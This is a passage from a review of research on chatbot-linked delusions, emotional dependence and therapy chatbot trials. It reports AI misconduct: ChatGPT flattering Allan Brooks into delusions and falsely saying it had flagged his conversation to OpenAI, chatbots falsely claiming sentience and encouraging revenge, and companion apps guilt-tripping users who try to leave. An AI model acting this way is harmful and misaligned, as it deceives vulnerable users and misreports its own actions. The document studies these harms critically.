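The model's biggest omission is mental illness. Its simulated user will change her mind if she gets enough honest evidence, even when she is 99% confident, whereas a person with a delusion, by definition, won't. The model shows that flattery can make a healthy reasoner confidently wrong, but it probably takes something more to turn that error into a clinical delusion.

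### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented individual case is that of Allan Brooks, who used ChatGPT in May 2025. His transcripts contain over a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and that the episode lasted about three weeks. According to Adler, ChatGPT convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report his discoveries to the US National Security Agency.

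Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him but carried on, much like their forewarned user. He eventually let go of the delusion with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. That fits the feedback-loop account, since Gemini's replies didn't build on weeks of shared assumptions, although a sceptical friend might have helped just as much.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it would escalate the conversation for OpenAI to review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him.

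Adler also ran the transcripts through safety classifiers, programs that label messages for particular kinds of behaviour. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them earlier that year. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* says the sample was 200 messages, a small part of the whole. The percentages don't show how far these chats differed from ordinary ones, in which agreement is often harmless. They do show that OpenAI already had tools that could detect the pattern, whether or not it used them.

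### Three kinds of case

Brooks had delusions without other reported symptoms, and the same may be true of Eugene Torres, an accountant whom Chandra and colleagues describe. Torres had no history of mental illness but came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. His case is harder to interpret because ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality.

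A more serious claim is that these conversations can contribute to new psychiatric illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can include delusions. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs.

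The man contacted several politicians, and as his behaviour became more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward. Doctors found no physical illness or history of drug use. Staff gave him benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, against his will, and his symptoms faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

His doctors had ruled out the most obvious alternatives, which makes this one of the better cases for a chatbot contributing to new illness. Still, mania often begins in early adulthood and makes people sleep less and throw themselves into projects, so some of those eight weeks of intense use could have been an early symptom. A case report can't show what would have happened to him without ChatGPT.

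*You're Not Crazy* describes new psychosis in a 26-year-old who used a chatbot, and acknowledges that several existing risk factors can make a person prone to psychosis. It names immersion and deification (treating the chatbot as a kind of god) as warning signs in how people use chatbots.

In other patients, the illness clearly came first or had another likely cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks of antipsychotic medication, he had improved little, had become more secretive, and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused a psychosis that doctors had already diagnosed, but it may have made recovery harder.

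Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attribute their patient's episode to drugs. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could be dangerous whatever started the episode.

The cause of a delusion is sometimes hard to identify. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who was hearing voices and had delusions of grandeur when she arrived at hospital. Her parents had found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a cold, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain, so the chat log alone is weak evidence of what made her ill.

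### Evidence from chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected logs of these conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group, and had Gemini 3 Flash label 391,562 messages. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. Nine of the 19 logs included a new pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed AI sentience. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but chats with the newer GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusional content.

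Romantic messages and claims of chatbot sentience often occurred together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply within three messages that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Synthetic empathy may itself supply the content of a delusion, because a remark like "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" comforts the user while falsely claiming that the chatbot has a soul.

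Some delusions led to thoughts of violence. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. Across the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time.

Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt harmed, and they excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how often ordinary users develop delusions. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Conversations with claims of sentience may have been longer because the claims kept people talking, or because people who were already absorbed drew out more such claims.

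### Evidence from health records

Health records cover many more people in much less detail. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and fewer than five were classed as mania or related states. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

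*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. AI can feature in a delusion without having contributed to it, since people have long built delusions around the technology of their day.

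*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint, classifies the chatbot's role in each of 28 cases as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. In 64% of cases, the chatbot was an amplifier that worsened existing symptoms. In 21%, it was the object of the delusion. It was rarely a catalyst that brought on new symptoms. These ratings depend on what clinicians happened to write down, and nobody has validated the rating system clinically.

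Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. This does not show that chatbots caused most of these first episodes, since a first episode can begin well before a chatbot becomes involved. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. Age may matter too, because first episodes usually happen to younger people, who use chatbots more.

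Twenty-four of the cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. Chatbot use was also growing quickly then, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of this was due to the model and how much to the larger number of users.

Both studies probably undercount these cases, because doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots and people who never sought treatment, possibly including many like Brooks, wouldn't appear in psychiatric records. The figures also can't show the risk per chatbot user, because neither study had data on how many patients used chatbots.

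### The dispute over cause and name

Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, holds that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Munkholm and Østergaard go further, concluding that their case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Østergaard, who also led the Danish records study, told Aarhus University that a causal link is difficult to prove, but that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

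Østergaard's caution about worsened illness seems justified. The proposed mechanism is plausible, clinicians in several countries have described it, and amplification was the most common pattern at Vanderbilt. A March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry* also supports his caution. According to Psychiatric News, every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages at a rate the researchers considered clinically unacceptable.

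There is much weaker evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It consists mainly of a few case reports in which heavy use is hard to separate from early symptoms. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. On that view, neither the person nor the chatbot is the sole cause of the illness.

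Chatbots can also differ in how much they contribute to a user's delusions, and reinforcing them is not inevitable. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, whereas Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT tried to calm things down.

"AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without assuming anything about the person's illness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases would be diagnosed with. It also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, because in the classic form a person with a genuine psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them, and a chatbot does not have psychosis.

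Dohnány and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that they used words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. Their loop requires the chatbot's replies to follow the user's claims, but it does not require the chatbot to be ill. The objection is therefore stronger against the label than against the mechanism. But labels influence what people expect, and "AI psychosis" suggests that the user is psychotic and that AI is the cause, when often neither is established.

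Better evidence about the order of events would be more useful than a better name for "AI psychosis." UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by researchers there and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Dated messages could show whether sleeplessness and strange ideas began before or after the heavy chatbot use.

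## How emotional dependence on a chatbot develops

Emotional dependence means relying on a system for comfort in a way that is hard to give up and that interferes with other relationships or activities. The main difficulty in studying it is establishing the order of events. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. A one-time survey can't distinguish these possibilities, so the most useful studies follow people over time or randomly assign them to different chatbots.

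### From comfort to reliance

Suppose the student who failed the chemistry test gets sympathy from a companion chatbot at one in the morning and feels better. On the next bad night, the student opens the app sooner. After a few weeks, the student has told the chatbot about the roommate, the family and the trouble sleeping, and talking to it takes less effort than explaining everything to someone new. The student starts to look forward to the conversations and misses them when the app is down. If things go badly, the student turns down invitations to stay in and chat, and has fewer people to talk to the next time something goes wrong.

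At first, users get real relief from talking to a chatbot. According to Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I*, studies have found that an AI companion can ease loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) describe research in which Replika users called the chatbot a friend and said it had reduced their loneliness and anxiety, although they knew it was software. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports that LGBTQ+ people, autistic people and survivors of abuse found such chatbots particularly valuable.

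Relief encourages people to return to the chatbot, which is easy to do. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that it is available day and night at little or no cost, and that users needn't worry about annoying it. Users therefore confide more, which strengthens both the bond and their reliance on it.

The evidence for displacement is weaker. Shankar and colleagues cite one study of Replika users who had replaced sleep, meals and human company with the chatbot, and another in which 13% of students said the chatbot had displaced human relationships. In a third study, 60% of Replika users treated it as a substitute for a romantic relationship. But some of those users may have had no partner and no prospect of one, in which case the chatbot didn't displace a relationship.

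### Telling attachment from dependence

People can use a chatbot often without depending on it emotionally. Someone who practises Spanish with one for an hour every evening is a heavy user but may feel no attachment to it.

Psychologists recognise attachment, an emotional bond, by four signs. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, lists them as wanting to stay close, feeling distress at separation, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the relationship to cope elsewhere. It cites a study of 14 Replika users as evidence that people form such bonds with AI companions. None of these signs is harmful in itself, and the last is a benefit. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* describes a questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, that measures tendencies such as seeking reassurance from AI. A high score on it also doesn't show that the person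 is worse off.

Harmful dependence requires some cost to the user as well, such as lost sleep, neglected friends or repeated failure to cut down. The best-known experiment, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used four questionnaires to look for such costs:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | What it asks about | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
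| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | How often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply | 1 to 4 |
| Socialising | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | How many relatives or friends a person hears from monthly or could ask for help | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items | Needing a relationship and struggling to do without it | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use that disrupts everyday life | 1 to 5 |

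A higher score is worse on every scale except the one for socialising. That scale counts contacts, so the score can stay the same while a person feels lonelier. All four scales also depend on people describing themselves accurately, which is hard for someone who hasn't noticed that a habit has become a problem.

### The MIT and OpenAI experiment

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100 each, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

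The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT:

- Text, with the advanced voice feature switched off.
- A neutral voice, which a system prompt made more professional and emotionally distant than usual.
- An engaging voice, which a system prompt made livelier than usual.

They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a non-personal one, such as a request for help with budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. Each combination of version and conversation type formed a group, making nine groups of about 109 people.

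By the end of the four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as term time, holidays or bad weather.

The random assignment allows firmer conclusions about the differences between the groups. The current version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports no significant effects of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes.

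In their earlier analysis, which adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, the researchers had found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use among people with either voice than among those with text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Press coverage often relied on these results, but they deserve less weight because the version people were assigned could have influenced how long they chose to use ChatGPT. Adjusting for time therefore makes the comparison between randomly assigned groups less fair.

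The experiment was also a weak test of warmth. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations and found more emotional cues in ChatGPT's text replies than in those of either voice, so comparing the engaging voice with text did not simply compare a warm chatbot with a cold one.

### What heavy use can show

Participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, and the clearest pattern in the experiment was that those who used it longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use, whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total time and found that the heaviest users had significant declines in socialising and significant increases in dependence and problematic use.

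Participants averaged about 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest users averaged less than 28. So little chatting is unlikely to have crowded out many friendships, which makes it more likely that some of the heavy users were already struggling.

Suppose Ana and Ben start university in October. Ana is lonely and chats with ChatGPT for 25 minutes a day, while Ben has friends and uses it for five. In November, Ana is still the lonelier of the two. The chatbot might have had no effect on her, or even helped a little. It might have made her lonelier, if she chatted through evenings when she could have met people. Or she might have started chatting because she was lonely and then met fewer people because she was chatting.

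Researchers can compare Ana with someone who was just as lonely in October but chatted less, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores. This helps, but it can't account for what happens afterwards. If Ana's boyfriend left her in mid-October, the break-up could explain both the extra chatting and the loneliness.

Loneliness at the start of the study was by far the strongest predictor of loneliness at the end. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as a social partner, reported more dependence and problematic use. Those who tended to become strongly attached to other people ended up lonelier. These traits may help identify people at risk, but the analyses were exploratory, and trust could be as much a result of dependence as a cause.

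According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding that more ChatGPT use necessarily does harm.

### A small group of emotional users

Participants in the experiment were asked to chat every day, which may not resemble ordinary use. Phang and colleagues therefore also analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, using automated classifiers so that nobody read them. The classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness, affection, requests for support and the chatbot's use of pet names. The researchers compared the heaviest users of the advanced voice feature, meaning anyone among its top 1,000 users on a given day, with a random sample of people who used it.

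Most people rarely had emotional conversations, even among the some 6,000 heavy users whom the researchers studied in detail. Most of the signs appeared in less than 1% of the typical heavy user's conversations, or in none. The rates rose steeply only in the top tenth, and a few people showed the signs in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore hide the people who matter most for this subject.

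The researchers followed the heavy users for up to three months. Emotional use stayed flat or declined for most of them but increased for a small group. The data can't show whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey in November 2024. Only a minority of respondents, even among the heavy users, considered ChatGPT a friend. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so even one in a thousand would have been 400,000 people.

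### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that changed the chatbot's warmth directly. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, identified a pattern of activity inside Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that made it act as if it wanted a relationship with the user. It would joke, express feelings, claim to have had human experiences and show a personal interest in the user.

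The researchers adjusted the model's relationship-seeking behaviour by adding or subtracting this pattern. The behaviour was strongest at +1, while at 0 the model behaved normally and at −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels, and each participant talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

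In the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Relationship-seeking models nevertheless increased separation distress (how sad participants felt when conversations ended) by an average of 6 points, and participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Over the month, separation distress rose with every kind of model, but faster with relationship-seeking ones, while the sense of being understood declined.

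Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern from addiction research, in which people want something more and more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants individually showed the pattern. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person developed it. One more person developed it for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model instead of politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

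These are early signs of possible dependence, not diagnoses. Each person's classification came from the trend in a few ratings over four weeks. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and it is normal to feel a little sad when a month-long routine ends.

At the end of the study, the researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% chose to. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study where people had talked to a model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. The behavioural evidence is weaker than the ratings. Moderately relationship-seeking models drew the most goodbyes, but so many people also said goodbye to the coldest model that relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly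 overall.

A moderate dose of +0.5 produced the most attachment, and people liked the strongest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. A chatbot doesn't need to be effusive to encourage attachment, and a moderately friendly one may encourage more. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, which is evidence against the idea that attachment depends on the chatbot knowing the user's history.

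Relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. The models improved mood by about 2.5 points after a conversation, but the benefit faded over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But the personal group was no worse off than people who had talked to a model only once, so they may have missed a small benefit from other conversations rather than been harmed.

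Like the experiment by MIT and OpenAI, this one did not find that a warmer chatbot made people measurably more or less lonely within four weeks. But Kirk and colleagues also have randomised evidence that a relationship-seeking manner increases attachment. Their larger sample and much sharper contrast between warm and cold chatbots probably explain why they found effects that the earlier experiment didn't. Their participants were adults from the general population, so the results may understate the effect on people in distress or on adolescents, many of whom prefer a relational style.

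### What happens after a month

Longer studies can test both directions of the link between chatbots and loneliness. The basic idea is to fit two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

People who use chatbots more may become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict, and lonely people may later increase their use. If both happen, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

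Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness and that loneliness predicts chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict lower connection. If loneliness and chatbot use reinforced each other, both effects should appear on the same measure, but each appeared on a different one. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, and PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* notes that an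 observational study like theirs can't establish causes.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later and to confide in it more. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person accounted for most of that link.

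This fits the idea of displacement, but the effect was tiny. Initial use one standard deviation above average predicted wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A person who loses touch with friends may become unhappy and then turn to Character.AI.

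Other results are evidence against harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use predicted loneliness, but chatbot use didn't directly predict it.

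The short experiments and the year-long surveys don't necessarily conflict. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without providing what a person needs in the long run. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a year-long randomised experiment. There is good evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots and that a warm manner increases attachment, but only tentative evidence that the attachment makes people lonelier.

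### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Users who are attached to a chatbot can also be harmed even if they don't overuse it, because the company may change or withdraw it. The Replika users who grieved over the loss of erotic role-play still had the app, but they felt that the character they knew was gone.

Even temporary outages can distress users. TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* reports that the UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community about AI companions with more than two million users. During outages, users reported what they called "symptoms of withdrawal", including anxiety, depression, disturbed sleep and neglected responsibilities. People who post about an outage are probably more attached than those who don't, so these posts show that such distress occurs but not how common it is.

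General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had valued GPT-4o as a companion and found its replacement cold. After many users complained, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. Before the removal, heavy users in the survey by Phang and colleagues reported slightly more distress than others at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality.

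OpenAI had reason to retire GPT-4o because the model was sycophantic, but removing it hurt people who had come to rely on it. A replacement that is only colder may make the loss worse. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### Tactics that discourage leaving

Some companion apps also make it harder to end an ordinary conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The tactics included guilt, fear of missing out and descriptions of physically holding the user back. If the student typed "I should sleep now", a chatbot might reply that it will be lonely all night, mention a secret it was about to share, or write that it grabs the student's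 arm.

These tactics significantly increased engagement when researchers tested them on people from the general population. Staying for a few more messages isn't dependence, and the audit doesn't show that anyone became dependent as a result. But the tactics work against users when they try to stop, which is also when a break reminder is meant to help. Difficulty stopping is one sign that distinguishes problematic use from a harmless habit. The sixth app used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot can evidently operate without them.

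## Therapy and support chatbots: benefits and failures

Good treatment should leave people needing less of it, so a therapy chatbot has nearly the opposite purpose to a companion chatbot that urges users to keep chatting. Several trials suggest that chatbots can ease depression over a few weeks. But a sympathetic chatbot can also fail people clinically by comforting someone whom a therapist would have questioned, challenged or referred elsewhere.

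### Access, privacy and alliance

For many people with a mental illness, the alternative to a chatbot is no therapist at all. Shankar and colleagues report that more than 75% of people with severe mental disorders get no treatment in low- and middle-income countries, and more than 50% in rich countries. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports an average wait of more than three months for mental health services. Of the 27 studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, 26 mentioned chatbots' round-the-clock availability as an advantage. In one of them, children with cancer used a chatbot only at night, for anxiety that daytime services hadn't dealt with.

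Some people also find it easier to confide in a machine. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer feared judgement less, and were more willing to show sadness, than people who believed a human was operating it. But this feeling of privacy can be misleading, because a chatbot company may store the conversation and share it, whereas a therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality.

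Warmth might also keep people in treatment. Psychologists call the working bond between patient and therapist, including their agreement on goals, the "therapeutic alliance." In one study that Shankar and colleagues review, users gave a chatbot an average of 3.76 out of 5 on a standard alliance questionnaire, comparable to scores for in-person therapy. The questionnaire measures how users feel about the chatbot, so a high score doesn't show that the treatment works.

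### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College that uses generative AI to compose new replies instead of choosing them from a script. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and the rest to a waiting list.

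Among participants with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by 51% on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Depression often lifts somewhat without treatment, so the comparison with the waiting list is more useful. Researchers usually express such a comparison as an effect size:

d = (average symptoms without treatment − average symptoms with treatment) / standard deviation

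The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and a positive d here means treatment helped. Shankar and colleagues give large effect sizes for Therabot, 0.845 for depression and 0.840 for anxiety. If scores follow a bell curve, the depression figure means the average Therabot user did better than about 80% of people on the waiting list.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a chatbot get attention, regular prompts and a reason to hope. The trial shows that using Therabot was better than waiting, but it can't show whether the chatbot's empathy made the difference. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which users of a commercial app can't usually count on.

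### Newer and tougher comparisons

A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 used a more demanding comparison, face-to-face group therapy. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), university students in psychological distress had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the platform used it more, and greater use was linked to improvement.

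That fits the idea that warmth keeps people in treatment. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to feel a strong alliance, so students who were already getting better may have liked the platform more. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers consider such systems best suited to early help or to supplementing other care.

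Kuta and colleagues compared a specialised chatbot with an ordinary one in a pilot trial. 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy (a brief method built around small practical steps), 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 received no intervention. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks, and no clinician supervised them. ChatMind sent users to national helplines if it detected crisis language, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's existing safeguards for the other group.

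After three weeks, both chatbot groups scored lower than the untreated group on one depression questionnaire, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure, although the trial was too small to show that they were equally effective. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

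Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports less encouraging results from a year-long study, in which giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their symptoms of anxiety or depression. Some mothers may have used the chatbot little or not at all, which might explain part of the result, but a health service can't make its patients use one either.

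Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, put the average benefit well below Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one that covers 20 randomised trials. The pooled effect on depression was 0.21, which would put the average user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. Under a stricter calculation, the plausible range included zero effect. Anxiety did not improve significantly. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

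Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on depression but almost none on anxiety. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* covers 15 trials and reports a small to moderate effect on depression, but no significant effect on generalised anxiety after adjusting for publication bias (the tendency of favourable results to get published). Weak trials make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they haven't necessarily exaggerated it, because the better trials in the second analysis reported larger benefits.

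These benefits are hard to attribute to synthetic empathy. Eight of the ten chatbots that Yuan and colleagues studied chose their replies from prepared material, and the pooled effect on depression across all ten was no smaller than the effect found in the analysis of generative chatbots. Comparisons between different sets of trials are rough, but this one suggests that structured exercises may produce much of the benefit. According to Yesil, generative chatbots showed more empathy than rule-based ones but did not create a stronger alliance than other conversational programs.

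### Why the results don't transfer

Therabot's developers don't think their results apply to companion chatbots, which they say "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

A therapy chatbot can change after its developers have tested it. Anvari and Wehbe's *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy* gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot meant to help people with eating disorders. Tessa originally followed fixed rules, but it began to offer harmful weight-loss tips after it gained generative features. A trial of the rule-based version would not have shown how the generative version would behave.

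People also use chatbots differently outside trials. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that studies of benefit typically involve clinical oversight and a chatbot made for mental health. Much of the reported harm involves people who turned to a general-purpose chatbot on their own, without a clinician.

In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy chatbot, which complicates this argument. The result suggests that a general-purpose chatbot can ease low mood in some adults for a few weeks. But the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and only 60 people used ChatGPT. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100, there would still be a 55% chance that nobody in a group of 60 was harmed (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55).

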